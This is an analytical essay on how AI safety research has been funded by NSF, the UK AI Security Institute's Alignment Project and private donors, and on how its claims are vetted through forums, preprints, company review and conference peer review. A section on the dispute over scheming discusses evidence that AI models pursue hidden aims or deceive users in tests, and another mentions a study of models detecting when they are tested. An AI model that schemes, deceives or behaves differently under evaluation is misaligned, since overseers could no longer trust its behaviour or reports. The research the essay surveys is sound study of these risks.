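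A public agency first publishes a call, which sets the subject, the deadline and who may apply. NSF's *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023) is typical. The applicant writes a project description of up to 15 pages, adds a budget and a plan for handling data, and submits them through the university. An NSF programme officer then usually sends the proposal to three to ten outside specialists, who judge whether it would advance knowledge and benefit society. The officer uses their advice to make a recommendation to a division director. If the director approves, another office checks the finances and issues the award, and a professor who hires someone before then does so at their own risk.

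NSF tries to give applicants an answer within six months of the deadline. The Long-Term Future Fund, a private fund that often pays independent researchers, had a median response time of 29 days, according to *April 2023*, a report on its grants (Bergal, 2023). The table shows timelines for two researchers who start writing on the day NSF published its call, assuming that the application to the private fund takes two weeks to write.

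| | NSF | Long-Term Future Fund |
|---|---|---|
| Starts writing | 27 February 2023 | 27 February 2023 |
| Applies | 26 May 2023 | 13 March 2023 |
| Gets an answer | By 26 November 2023 | About 11 April 2023 |
| Work begins | Early 2024, or autumn 2024 with a new doctoral student | April or May 2023 |

The last row depends on who does the work. A private grant often pays the applicant, who can start at once. A professor may first have to recruit a student, and American doctoral programmes mostly admit students once a year, so the work then begins about 18 months after the call.

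NSF applicants rejected in late November had about seven weeks to revise their proposals before the programme's second and last deadline, on 16 January 2024. Across all subjects, NSF has usually funded 20% to 30% of proposals. At a 25% success rate in each round, someone who applied to both would have a 44% chance of winning a grant. Private grants can also be hard to win. FLI funded only about one in eight of its applicants in 2015.

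Chemists and biologists wait just as long for funding, so the slow cycle alone can't explain why AI safety in particular grew up outside universities. But the wait does more harm in a subject whose experiments depend on the latest models, and it puts off people who expect AGI within a few years. Private money was also unreliable. Applications to the Long-Term Future Fund rose from 35 a month in late 2021 to 90 a month in early 2023, while the money available for such projects shrank. Bergal estimated that the fund's stricter standard would have ruled out 28% of the grants it made earlier in 2022.

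### What governments supported before 2023

The American government spent about $1.1 billion on unclassified AI research in 2015, according to *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), a report by the National Science and Technology Council, which coordinates science policy for the White House. One per cent of that, $11 million, would have exceeded FLI's whole first round of grants.

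Some public money did go to safety in the broad sense. The defence agency DARPA ran programmes on explainable AI, on resistance to deceptive inputs, and on assured autonomy, which means producing evidence that a self-driving vehicle or similar machine will behave safely. NSF and Amazon jointly funded research on fairness. Researchers in all these areas had working systems to test, and the agencies could find specialists to judge their proposals.

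In the council's 2016 report, its committee agreed with private-sector experts that AI as capable as people in every area was at least decades away, and concluded that long-term concerns "should have little impact on current policy". The committee argued that the government should take almost exactly the same near-term steps whether or not the fears were justified. These steps were to work on the security, privacy and safety problems of existing systems, and to invest in research on longer-term capabilities and how to manage them.

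The committee thought of safety mainly as an engineering problem. A robot that works in a laboratory may fail in a street full of things its designers did not foresee, and the people who build aircraft, bridges and power plants know a lot about preventing such failures. Learning from them is sensible for self-driving cars, but it helps prepare for much more capable systems only if solutions to present problems carry over to later ones. The two sides in the 2020 argument over how much academic work contributes to AI safety also disagreed about whether they do.

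The government could have chosen more specific problems. MIRI's *White House submissions and report on AI safety* (2016) reprints excerpts from responses to a White House request for information. In one of them, Bostrom's institute proposed four topics that it called "shovel ready", all of which could have become doctoral projects in machine learning. These were keeping a system's behaviour on track when feedback is rare, making sure it does not resist interruption, stopping it from satisfying the letter of its objective in destructive ways, and inferring what people want from their behaviour.

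In *White House OSTP Report Underestimates the Impact of AI* (Hibbard, 2016), Bill Hibbard objected to the report's comparison of AI with mobile computing. He suspected that officials knew better but played down the subject to avoid alarming the public. He offered no direct evidence, and the responses suggest a simpler explanation, that officials repeated what most experts had told them.

### Disbelief, reviewers or a lack of applicants

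Many experts doubted the risk from superintelligent AI. Stephen Smith, responding for AAAI, the main American AI association, wrote that most AI researchers were sceptical about the kind of AI described in Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. Sven Koenig, responding for a similar group within the Association for Computing Machinery, wrote that such systems were decades away and might never exist. An agency that takes advice from these bodies has little reason to fund research on controlling superintelligence.

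Yet the sceptics did not oppose safety research. In the same response, Smith called for a new discipline of AI safety engineering and funding for it. He thought that losing control of an AI system was no different from losing control of any other autonomous machine, so methods from other fields of engineering would apply. Ian Goodfellow of OpenAI asked for public money to study how systems could learn what their users want, before serious problems occurred. Disbelief therefore explains the kind of safety research that governments chose much better than it explains why there was so little of it.

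Reviewers from existing fields were probably another obstacle. NSF looks for reviewers who are experts in the fields a proposal draws on, which is difficult if hardly any senior people work on the subject. A control theorist can judge a proof that a robot will stay on its path, but may not be able to judge a proposal about an AI system's goals. Australian grant committees were somewhat less likely to fund interdisciplinary proposals, and the same may be true of American committees. Applicants to NSF can suggest reviewers, but the programme officer doesn't have to use them.

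It is also possible that few people applied. MIRI was still trying out grant writing in 2013, and independent researchers could not apply to the 2023 programme because NSF accepted proposals only from American universities and certain research nonprofits. But applicants to FLI's 2015 call requested $105 million, enough to fill a programme of $10 million a year for a decade. Many of those proposals may have been weak or only loosely connected with advanced AI, but Open Philanthropy had found more good ones than FLI could fund.

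Disbelief in the long-term risk is the best-supported explanation, and it probably made the other two problems worse. Agencies that did not take the risk seriously issued no calls for proposals on it, so anyone who wanted to study it had to compete in a general programme, where the reviewers came from neighbouring fields. Many academics would not have thought that worth several months of work. Nobody outside the agencies can count the failed proposals, because NSF keeps its reviews confidential.

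### The American programme of 2023

NSF's Safe Learning-Enabled Systems programme offered $20 million over two years. In each year NSF expected to make up to five awards of at most $800,000 and up to four of at most $1.5 million. If every award were the maximum size, the yearly cost would be

(5 × $0.8 million) + (4 × $1.5 million) = $10 million.

That is about 0.9% of what the government spent on AI research in 2015, and a smaller share of what it was spending by 2023.

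Open Philanthropy gave NSF $5 million for the programme, a quarter of the total, but had much less control than it had over its own grants. NSF chose the reviewers and the winners. Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures could observe the process and read unsigned reviews, but their employees could not take part in any proposal, even unpaid. This was a considerable change for a donor that usually backed people it knew. In exchange, it got the judgement of outside specialists and, if NSF supplied the rest of the money, $15 million in public funding.

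The call allowed for alignment research. NSF wanted to prevent visible errors and crashes, but also less obvious failures, such as a system "competently achieving unintended objectives". It welcomed methods for inspecting a model's internal logic, which would include much interpretability research. It excluded projects that would make a system safer mainly by making it more accurate, a useful rule against academics relabelling their existing work as safety research. It also excluded work on defence against deliberate attacks.

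Every applicant had to define safety precisely, state the conditions under which the system would be safe, and explain how to test that claim. NSF returned proposals without review if they lacked any required section. These conditions were reasonable for public money and suited engineers who already worked with formal guarantees, but researchers who wanted to find out what alignment would mean for a much more capable system would have struggled to meet them.

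Later in 2023 NSF announced 11 awards totalling $10.9 million, all to university teams. Judging by NSF's short summaries, eight dealt with robots, vehicles, power systems or the theory of systems that learn by trial and error. One, at Wisconsin, was about detecting data unlike a model's training data. Only two were mainly about generative AI. A Harvard team would look for theoretical guarantees that systems such as ChatGPT will not stray from their intended behaviour, in the "near and long term". A team from UCLA and Illinois would develop ways to check that an AI program's output stays within safety constraints.

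Two awards out of 11 is a small share for a programme partly paid for by a donor worried about advanced AI. Some of the other eight may turn out to be relevant, since developers also use trial-and-error learning to train language models. But the list looks much more like the engineering programme the White House described in 2016 than the topics Bostrom's institute had proposed. The wording of the call, the reviewers and the applicants may all have contributed, and the list of winners alone doesn't show which mattered most.

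NSF set no deadline after January 2024 and has archived the programme. Some of the research continues. The grant-listing site GrantEngine shows a jointly funded award on self-driving vehicles that apparently runs until July 2027. According to the commercial grants site Granted AI, DARPA and NSF were planning a forum called AI Forge in mid-2026 to pay for university-led projects.

### Britain's Alignment Project

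The AI Security Institute had already made smaller grants on the wider effects of AI, including to researchers at Leeds and King's College London. Its Alignment Project had a narrower focus, and invited proposals on how to stop AI systems from carrying out dangerous actions even when they attempt them, and how to design systems that don't attempt them. Nearly nine years after the 2016 report, the official position had changed greatly, at least in Britain.

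The UK AI Security Institute planned to move much faster than NSF. Its *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* (2025) gives 30 July 2025 as the launch date and 10 September as the deadline for short applications. The institute allowed one week to choose a shortlist. Each shortlisted applicant then had about four weeks to improve the proposal with a member of the institute's research staff, who took no part in the final decision. Its *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025) said that winners would hear between 5 and 19 November, at most 16 weeks after the launch. The government announced the winners publicly on 20 February 2026. FLI had taken a little over five months in 2015, so a public funder can plan to work at about the speed of a private one.

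The institute wanted projects to start within about two weeks of signing the agreement, which caused trouble for universities. An applicant pointed out that nobody could recruit a researcher in that time, and staff replied that applicants could build recruitment into their timetable.

The UK AI Security Institute received more than 800 applications for alignment research funding from 466 institutions in 42 countries, according to its *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. It shortlisted 101 and funded 60, or about 7%, from eight countries. By then the fund had grown from £15 million to £27 million, an average of £450,000 per project. Individual grants ranged from £50,000 to £1 million.

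Some of this money was private. The Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development* puts OpenAI's contribution at £5.6 million, about a fifth of the total. Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Anthropic and several philanthropic funds also contributed, as did public bodies in Canada and Australia. So companies were helping to pay for research on how to control their own products. A professor considering a grant would want to know that some funders, unlike the donors to NSF's programme, could apply their own scoring methods to applications, and that the institute left any limits on publication to be settled case by case.

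Several of the projects are clearly about advanced AI. At Stanford, Ben Van Roy will build a mathematical model of how training could produce a misaligned system that poses a catastrophic risk, according to Stanford MS&E's *MS&E faculty among AI Alignment Project awardees*. Researchers in Tübingen will study whether models can detect when they are being tested. UK AI Security Institute staff also highlighted a project by economists at Yale and MIT to apply incentive theory to AI systems, and one by Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford on making the results of training more predictable.

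Four of six projects described by the funding institute or by the winners' employers are led from universities. The fifth is led by researchers at the ELLIS Institute in Tübingen, a research institute, and the sixth belongs to LawZero, a nonprofit founded by the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio. Six projects are too few to estimate the universities' share of all 60, and the sample may overrepresent universities because they are keen to publicise their awards. The awards show that the funder was willing to support nonprofits.

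The institute's rules were easier for a university to meet than for a small nonprofit or an independent researcher. It normally paid monthly in arrears, so the host organisation had to cover costs first. A large university can do this easily, but a small nonprofit might have to borrow. The lead applicant also needed an employment contract with the host. An independent researcher could apply, but would usually need a sponsoring organisation to manage the grant.

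In February 2026 the government promised a second funding round that summer. By August, the UK AI Security Institute was telling applicants in *The Alignment Project* that it was "unlikely to run a similar program in 2026", though it expected to offer other academic grants. Researchers can apply for later grants, but a department would want more certainty before creating a permanent post.

### Whether public money led or followed

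Public grants arrived too late to start the growth of safety research at universities. The number of safety papers at the three main machine-learning conferences rose from 101 in 2023 to 370 in 2024. The 11 teams funded by NSF had only just received their money, and each would have had to produce about 24 extra papers to account for the increase. The Alignment Project announced its first awards in 2026, after the number of papers had doubled again.

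Some of the same academics already had private support. Open Philanthropy had recommended about $15.7 million for alignment projects that used deep learning, with grants to professors at Stanford, Princeton, Toronto and other universities. One of those professors, Surya Ganguli, later received government funding through the Alignment Project.

The British programme may have more influence on what happens next, because it set out to attract people who had never worked on alignment. If a researcher costs £100,000 a year including overhead, £27 million would pay for 135 people for two years, slightly more than the 131 posts McAleese counted in university safety groups in 2025. The number of new people will be lower, since some of the money goes to nonprofits and to researchers who already worked on the subject. But even one grant can make a difference locally. The ELLIS Institute Tübingen's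 *ELLIS Institute PIs supported by UK government to research AI safety* (2026) reports that its award will support five full-time researchers for two years.

These grants can't keep people in universities. The institute recommended projects of 6 to 24 months and would not pay for a full four-year doctorate. It also excluded training costs, because it expected teams to have the skills already. If a professor moves to another university, the funding agreement ends. The grants suit an established professor with a few researchers ready to start, but a young academic who wants to build an AI safety group still needs a university to pay for the post.

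## How the research was checked without peer review

NSF's reviewers judged proposals before anyone had done the research. Peer reviewers at a journal or conference usually judge the results. Much safety research went through peer review, including most of the 383 papers that Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh reviewed. But other work appeared first, or only, on an online forum or as a preprint. Its authors depended on readers' comments and donors' judgement, and company researchers also needed their employer's permission to publish.

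### Comments on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum

On LessWrong, authors publish immediately and readers criticize the work in comments below the post. Everyone can follow the argument, and the author can reply or correct the post the same day. The AI Alignment Forum, an offshoot of LessWrong, is harder to join. Its members vet newcomers instead of vetting each paper as a journal's referees do. Transformer reports that newcomers must first win "significant trust" from existing members, for example by posting a lot of good alignment research on LessWrong, and that a job in alignment is not enough.

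Some researchers think this system is better than a journal. David Krueger's post *Publish or perish* (2023) urged safety researchers to write for academics. In the comments, someone who had just moved from neuroscience to LessWrong called waiting for peer review an "insane slowdown". The commenter argued that experts discuss a journal article in private, while anyone can read and join the discussion under a post.

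Comments were a good way to check McAleese's 2025 count of safety researchers, because he had published a figure for each organisation and readers could correct the ones they knew about. Someone who worked at CHAI knew how many people worked there, which a journal referee probably would not have known.

Forum readers check claims less reliably when the checking takes days, because nobody has a duty to do it. A dull or difficult post may get no comments, whereas a journal editor would have to find referees for a paper like it. *An alignment journal coming soon*, Dan MacKinlay and Jess Riedel's announcement of a new journal, adds that trends and hype can draw readers' attention to the wrong work.

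Readers may also know the same literature as the author and miss the same things. One commenter under Krueger's post, a self-described outsider, complained that people discussing "semiotic physics", an attempt to understand language models through the mathematics of complex systems, wrote as if the idea were new when it wasn't. The commenter admitted to not following the mathematics, so this is weak evidence about that project. But researchers in language processing have made a similar complaint about newcomers to interpretability. A referee from the neighbouring field could have pointed out the earlier work.

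### How claims gain acceptance

In a 2024 article in the journal *First Monday*, Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues examined how the AI safety community produces and spreads knowledge. They looked at forums and career advice, forecasts of AI progress, research papers, and prize competitions. They argued that building the community and producing its knowledge reinforce each other. For example, a student might discover the subject on a forum, take career advice from people who write there, join an AI company, and then read safety papers on the same forum. According to the article's abstract, members work in companies, universities and policy organisations, so their ideas keep reaching the wider debate about AI.

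Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, says that Ahmed and colleagues found that the AI safety community relied heavily on trust and reputation, and had close networks and a shared jargon. This has advantages, since people who already trust one another don't need to start each discussion from the beginning. At a workshop described by Stanford's McCoy Family Center for Ethics in Society, Ahmed argued that the community's overlapping beliefs had made it enviably effective at building a field and spreading its ideas.

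However, agreement among such people is weaker evidence than it looks. Suppose each of ten readers has a 30% chance of noticing a mistake. If their chances are independent, the probability that all ten miss it is 0.7¹⁰, or about 3%. If they all learned the subject from the same essays and share the same blind spot, that probability could be as high as 70%.

Ahmed and colleagues studied how the community works, not how often its claims are wrong. Mainstream computer science may have a similar problem. Jenna Burrell and Jacob Metcalf, who edited the *First Monday* issue, argue that the wealth and ideology of "a small cohort of industrialists" limit what anyone can say in the field's main publications (quoted in Hendrix, *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, 2024). If they are right, a safety researcher who moved from a forum to a conference would meet new critics but would still be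 subject to the industrialists' influence.

### Why people did not submit papers

Researchers outside academia had given Krueger fairly mundane reasons for not submitting papers, such as being busy and not wanting to. In his post, he suggested an incentive they had not mentioned, which is that staying out of academic venues creates a "moat" around a researcher's work, because people who want to work on the subject have to come and ask, and no better-trained competitor shows that the work is wrong.

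Several commenters thought this far-fetched. One pointed out that forum posts are free and often easier to read than papers. Another thought it much more likely that people exaggerated the downsides of academic publishing because they found it boring and frustrating. Krueger answered that he was not accusing anyone of bad motives, and that more competition would push people to write more clearly. The boredom explanation seems better, since it fits what researchers had told Krueger, and someone who wanted to keep rivals away would be unlikely to post ideas on a public forum.

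Others defended skipping peer review. One commenter, who had worked on alignment full-time for two years without writing a peer-reviewed paper about it, thought that aiming for a machine-learning conference would halve the research done on some projects, or do worse if it changed what people worked on. He reached neuroscientists in other ways, and one had told him that he might be the first person to read a certain paper in detail, apart from the author's close collaborators and the referees.

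A commenter who wrote for both journals and forums replied that this man already had a doctorate and was unusually active in seeking out specialists. Many others, the commenter said, had never written a peer-reviewed paper and could easily mistake their work for progress, even if referees would have "quickly demolished" it as incomplete or as repeating something the writer had not read. The reply is strong because the people least able to judge their own work are also the least likely to know an expert who will judge it.

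Preprints were the usual compromise. The same commenter had helped turn two pieces of work into full preprints, one of them on Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop being useful once people aim at it. Both needed a lot of rewriting, which he thought worthwhile. Others had just converted their posts quickly, and the preprint server's moderators had rejected some of these submissions. The moderators check that a submission looks like research but don't referee it, so a preprint is easier to find and cite than a post but no better tested. The commenter suggested also sending the preprint to a journal and deciding whether to finish the process after reading the reviews.

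### Donors and employers as reviewers

Donors read research when deciding whether to renew a grant. Open Philanthropy's 2017 assessment of the FLI grants is an example, though it did not check the results closely. A donor mainly wants to know whether a group deserves more money, which depends on the group's record and people as much as on whether its proofs are correct. Outsiders often do not see the donor's reasoning.

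Donors could instead require their grantees to publish in academic venues. One commenter on *Publish or perish* objected that thousands of academics already depended on publications for their funding, and asked what another dozen would add. Someone replied that those academics were not being paid to study the right subjects. The objection still has some merit, because such a requirement would introduce the pressures that had put many people off academia.

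At companies, staff outside the research team also decide what gets published. Transformer reports that from around 2022, AI companies such as OpenAI and DeepMind restricted what their staff could publish as they began to commercialise their products. A former OpenAI employee described an "enormous apparatus" of policy, communications and legal staff who searched papers and blog posts for unflattering implications. Their comments were mostly about how a paper would look, and rarely about whether it was right. He said people avoided projects they did not expect to get cleared. A former researcher at the company also said claims about how good AI would be had to meet a much lower standard than claims about its downsides.

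These are anonymous accounts of one company, and other companies may behave differently. If they are accurate, outsiders would find the damage hard to repair, because every published paper may be sound. Suppose a company's researchers finish ten reassuring studies and ten worrying ones, and the company approves nine of the reassuring studies and three of the worrying ones for publication. Then 75% of the published studies would be reassuring, compared with half of all the studies. No referee or forum commenter could discover this by reading the 12 papers.

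### The dispute over scheming

"Lessons from a Chimp", a 2025 paper, criticises the evidence that AI models scheme, or pursue hidden aims while appearing to cooperate. It compares research on scheming with attempts in the 1970s to teach language to apes. Some of the teams believed their animals were forming sentences in sign language, until a closer study of recordings suggested that one well-known chimpanzee was largely copying his trainers.

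The critics thought that safety researchers could make the same mistake. In a passage quoted by Transformer, they wrote that most papers claiming to find "rogue" behaviour came from a small, overlapping set of authors. These authors belonged to a close community that had long argued very powerful AI might arrive soon, and people worried about a danger are prone to see signs of it. The journalist Sigal Samuel wrote in Vox that the critics wanted more careful claims because they took the risk of scheming seriously.

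To show that a particular result is wrong, a critic has to find a missing control or run another experiment. It isn't enough to point out that the authors know one another. If a model deceives its user in a test, for example, a researcher can remove the part of the prompt that might have encouraged it and see whether the deception stops. If it does, the deception in that test depended on that part of the prompt, but a different test might still reveal real scheming.

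Forum readers are badly placed to catch this kind of over-interpretation, because many of them share the author's expectations. Conference referees may not do much better if the organisers choose them from the same community. Universities and journals did not stop the ape researchers' early claims from spreading.

### What conference reviewers catch

NeurIPS has twice tested how consistent its reviewers are. In 2014 its programme chairs, Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, picked about 10% of the 1,678 submissions at random and sent each paper to two separate committees. They divided the reviewers between the committees at random and the senior members by hand, so that both committees covered the same subjects. The committees decided independently, and authors had to answer both sets of reviews. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021) describes the results and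 what later happened to the papers. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (2023) reports on a larger version that the organisers ran in 2021.

| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers that two committees judged | 166 | 882 |
| Papers on which they disagreed | 43 (25.9%) | 203 (23.0%) |
| Share of accepted papers that the other committee rejected | 49.4% | 50.6% |

Another committee would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. If the committees had chosen at random, at the conference's usual acceptance rate of 23.5%, each would have rejected 76.5% of the other's choices. The real committees agreed more often than that, but less often than many researchers had assumed.

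Cortes and Lawrence traced much of the disagreement to the reviewers' personal opinions. They treated each score as a sum,

score = f + b + e,

where f is the quality that all reviewers see in the paper, b is how generous the reviewer is in general, and e is the reviewer's own opinion of that paper. Across about 6,000 scores, the variance was 1.28 for f, 0.24 for b and 1.27 for e. After a correction for generosity, personal opinion accounts for 1.27 ÷ (1.28 + 1.27), or about half, of the variation in scores.

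They also checked how many citations the papers had seven years later. Among 414 accepted papers, the correlation between reviewers' scores and citations was 0.05, indistinguishable from zero. Among 680 rejected papers that had appeared elsewhere, those with higher scores tended to have more citations. Citations are a rough measure of a paper's worth, but this evidence suggests that reviewers were fairly good at recognising weak papers and poor at ranking good ones.

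Cortes and Lawrence point out that two committees could agree perfectly and both be wrong, for example by accepting the papers with the most references. Some disagreement may even help, because one committee may accept a kind of paper that another rejects. An unusual safety paper with a 25% chance at each of three conferences has a 58% chance of getting into at least one, but it would have no chance if all three rejected any paper on its subject.

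Very few of the disagreements were about serious mistakes. In 2021 the conference rejected four papers, less than 0.5% of those in the experiment, for a "fatal flaw" even though one of the two committees had accepted them. Nobody knows how many flaws both committees missed. Most of the other disagreements were probably about whether a paper was interesting or new enough.

Nobody has run such an experiment on forum comments, so there is no disagreement rate to compare with these figures. A dependable filter for weak work was probably the main thing safety researchers gave up by avoiding conferences. At NeurIPS in 2014, at least three people had to read every paper and explain their verdict, however obscure its author. The filter may have become less dependable since. Transformer reports that overworked academics increasingly hand their reviewing to ChatGPT, and that another large conference,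 ICML, has condemned the practice in its rules.

Peer review also often comes too late to affect what researchers believe. Adam Gleave of FAR.AI told Transformer that people have usually seen a conference's big papers on Twitter before it begins. The Chinese company DeepSeek released its well-known paper on the R1 model as a preprint months before *Nature* published it in September 2025, and many other researchers had already built on it by then.

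### How often anyone repeats the work

Referees seldom rerun a paper's experiments, so testing the results requires another team to replicate the work or try to refute it. In a pilot study of ten alignment papers, Navaie found that none cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external team's attempt to refute its central claim, though nine discussed their limitations seriously.

The sample was only ten papers, and Navaie coded them all alone. The 95% confidence interval for the share of papers with an independent check runs from zero to 27.8%. Other teams usually replicate a result after it appears, so a search of the original paper would miss most of their work, and the interval doesn't reflect this. A better test would look for later papers that repeated the experiment. The pilot also had no comparison group, and Navaie says replications are uncommon in mainstream AI, so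 the lack of replication may have little to do with where safety researchers work.

Navaie also scored eight influential papers from 0 to 2 on a longer list of good practices. They included OpenAI's report on GPT-4 and Anthropic's paper on "constitutional AI", which means training a model to follow written principles. All eight scored zero for complete reporting of failures and conflicts of interest, and for keeping a structured account of what remained uncertain. In Navaie's table, independent verification averages 0.75 to 1 for three of the four groups of papers, although he says it scored near zero in every group. A second person scored three of the papers and agreed with 83% of the original scores, so other people can apply the list fairly consistently. No one yet knows whether papers with higher scores are more often right.

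### A code of conduct for safety claims

Navaie proposes a code with eight principles. Researchers should be open about their methods, report failures and conflicts of interest, match their claims to their evidence, let others verify the work, preserve data and code, invite attempts to break the result, and track uncertainty. The eighth principle is "epistemic hygiene" in the list of duties, which includes labelling speculation clearly, but "decision relevance" in the scoring guide, meaning advice on what a decision-maker can safely conclude from the paper.

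The requirements grow with the consequences of being wrong.

| Type of claim | Minimum requirements |
|---|---|
| An early idea | Label guesses, list uncertainties, disclose conflicts of interest |
| A result meant to guide other research | Set out the analysis in advance, report negative results, supply what others need to repeat the work |
| A claim that a method reduces catastrophic risk | Independent replication or a hostile test, and a published report of attempts to break the method |
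| A claim used to justify releasing or regulating a system | All eight principles, with a documented exception for dangerous information |

Safety researchers sometimes have good reason to withhold details, since a paper on how to defeat a model's safeguards could help criminals. Navaie would let them redact a paper, delay its release, or share material only with approved outsiders. A committee including at least one person unconnected with the study would have to approve the restriction, sign a public record of it, and set a date or condition for reviewing it. This differs considerably from MIRI's policy of keeping its research private by default, which required no outside approval.

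He would also choose some important claims by lottery for independent checking, so that a laboratory could not steer the checkers away from its weakest result. Funders could pay for this by setting aside 5% to 10% of their safety research budgets. The three main private funders gave about $81 million in 2024, so this would be $4 million to $8 million a year if all of that money counted as research. Funders could afford that amount, and it would pay for many replications of work on small open models.

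It is less clear why anyone would adopt the code voluntarily. Navaie acknowledges that a company that paid for hostile tests of its own claims would fall behind competitors that did not. He suggests that conferences, funders or regulators could make the code compulsory. The lottery and the rules on withholding seem the most valuable parts, because they take decisions away from the people with the most to gain from them. A busy researcher could treat much of the rest as routine paperwork.

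### A journal for alignment

MacKinlay and Riedel plan a journal for work that needs closer checking than a blog post gets but doesn't suit a machine-learning conference, such as mathematical theories of how AI agents behave. The journal would pay its referees and name them. It would publish each accepted paper with a short guide by the reviewers, explaining whom the paper is for, what it contributes and where it is weak. Readers would learn more from this guide than from an acceptance alone, since the NeurIPS experiments suggest that another committee might well have rejected the same paper.

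The editors hope eventually to publish papers about a month after submission, with language models helping to find referees and flag errors that a machine can check. Their advisers include Geoffrey Irving of the AI Security Institute, Victoria Krakovna of Google DeepMind and the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, so the journal would have links to government, industry and universities. One organiser said that money from AI companies would probably bring more risk of bias than it was worth. They were more open to personal donations from current or former employees.

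A journal run by members of the community could reproduce some of the habits it is meant to correct. One commenter said that the many phrases in its announcement such as "core bet" and "counterfactually positive impact" would make general academics feel that the journal was not for them. The organisers replied that this was just how they tended to talk, and promised to use more conventional language. Whether they recruit referees from outside the community will matter more than the language they use.

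Forum readers most easily missed errors that took an outsider or a second experiment to find. Authors overlooked work in neighbouring fields, read too much into a model's behaviour, or relied on results that nobody had repeated. The journal could help most with overlooked work, if some of its referees come from those fields. It will do little at first about unrepeated experiments, because its organisers don't yet plan to publish replications of empirical work. Navaie's lottery would address those more directly. Neither proposal would uncover unfavourable results that a company chose not to publish, unless the company had agreed to report them before it knew what they were.

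## Standing with other scientists and with governments

A scientist may dismiss a safety paper because of who wrote it or because of what it says. A university post could reduce distrust of the author, but colleagues who think the claim is wrong would still object. Critics of AI safety research have often had both reasons, so it is hard to tell how much the field's origin outside universities hurt its standing.

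### What academics thought of the field

David Krueger said that most academics used to consider alignment "very fringe", which could refer to the people working on it or to their ideas. Naomi Saphra was more clearly describing the people when she told Transformer that academics felt the suspicion one has of somebody trying to "recruit you to their religion". Anyone who feels that way may stop listening before hearing the argument.

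Krueger has also written that some established researchers thought LessWrong's users were on "mount stupid", the point at which people know little about a subject but feel very sure of themselves. These researchers were put off by unsubstantiated claims on the forum, such as the claim that AIs might make decisions based on what other, imagined AIs would do. They came to think less of everyone who posted there, including careful authors.

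Nick Bostrom's reception is a rough test of whether university posts would have improved safety researchers' standing with other scientists. He had a post at Oxford, yet in 2016 most AI researchers were still sceptical about the kind of AI he described, according to the main American AI association. Safety papers from the leading AI companies are also cited more than those from leading American universities. Computer scientists seem to have cared more about researchers' claims and whether they had built AI systems than about whether they worked at a university. But Bostrom was a philosopher, so some may have distrusted him as an outsider.

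### Distrust in both directions

For *Studying People to Study AI*, a team from Toronto and McGill surveyed 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics and interviewed 17. Three interviewees questioned the rigour or neutrality of company research. One of them, a policy manager at a European nonprofit, said that companies have business reasons to make their models look robust. The manager thought it "very problematic" that people trust companies because the companies employ the best scientists. The manager's organisation pays for fellowships for university students, partly because universities have ethics committees to oversee studies of human subjects.

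The AI safety community may also distrust academia. A student who does technical research said there was "probably some prejudice" in the community, whose members, the student said, think that much of the good research hasn't come from traditional academia. This is one person's guess, but it fits the arguments on LessWrong against academic publishing.

The team mostly asked about research with human subjects, and opinions about institutions came up incidentally. About 71% of the survey respondents worked in academia, and company researchers were underrepresented. The interviews are good evidence that such distrust exists, but they can't show how common it is.

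### What AI researchers and the public say in surveys

AI Impacts, the forecasting project that FLI helped to fund, has surveyed AI researchers several times. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports the views of 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences or journals. About 70% thought safety research should have a higher priority than it did, according to DailyAI. Pillay (2024) overstated this result in TIME by writing that researchers "all agree" on the need to prioritise it.

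A team at University College London got a very different result by asking an open question, "What worries you most about AI?" Karanam reports in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that 3.4% of 3,718 answers were about existential risk and 4.0% were about alignment and control. Malicious use was the most common answer, at 10.6%. These results are compatible with the AI Impacts survey, in which between a third and a half of respondents gave more than a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome. Someone can hold that view and still worry more about fraud or propaganda that is already happening.

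In the London survey, about the same share of respondents in academia and in industry were most worried about existential risk, so academics do not seem unusually hostile to the idea. Some researchers may not know the arguments. Intelligibberish's *Only 3% of AI Researchers Worry About the Apocalypse* (2026) cites a survey in which only 21% of respondents had heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that an AI with almost any goal would have reason to gather resources and avoid being switched off. The site is a weak source, but the figure is plausible for a term that comes largely from the safety community.

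AI Impacts' experience suggests that how research is published can matter as much as who employs the author. Its first survey was the 16th most discussed paper in the world in 2017 and later appeared in an academic journal. Katja Grace, who leads the project, complains in its *FAQ* that people have underestimated how robust the surveys are. She thinks this may be partly because the blog post about the 2022 survey described the method too briefly. A referee would probably have asked for more detail.

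Americans trust scientists more than most other groups. In a Pew Research Center survey of 5,111 adults from October 2025, 77% were at least fairly confident that scientists act in the public interest, while business leaders and elected officials ranked last (Kennedy and Kikuchi, 2026, *Do Americans Think the Country Is Losing or Gaining Ground in Science?*). The survey can't show whether the public would see a safety researcher at a company mainly as a scientist or as someone who works for business leaders.

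Pew also asked how much different institutions contribute to American science. Among Democrats, 71% said universities contribute a great deal or quite a bit, and 45% said the same of private companies. Among Republicans, the figures were 46% and 56%. Both groups rated charitable foundations lower than universities or companies. A university affiliation might therefore impress Democrats more than Republicans, although people can think an institution contributes a lot without believing everything its researchers say.

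A university post would not necessarily protect safety researchers from public doubts about AI. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI Perceived More Negatively than Climate Science or Science in General* describes a survey in which Americans viewed AI scientists less favourably than climate scientists or scientists in general. The main reason was a belief that AI science has unintended consequences. The public might think better of safety researchers, who share that concern, but the survey did not separate them from other AI scientists.

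None of these surveys measures the effect of an author's institution. Measuring it would require showing readers the same paper with different information about its author.

### Experiments that reveal the author's employer

Researchers have done this with peer reviewers. Tomkins, Zhang and Heavlin (2017), in *Single versus Double Blind Reviewing at WSDM 2017*, ran an experiment at a conference on web search and data mining. Four people reviewed each paper. Two could see the authors' names and institutions, and two could not. Seeing a top university multiplied the odds of a favourable review by 1.58, and seeing a top company multiplied them by 2.10. If a reviewer without this information has a probability p of recommending a paper, multiplying the odds by k changes the probability to

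k × p ÷ (1 − p + k × p).

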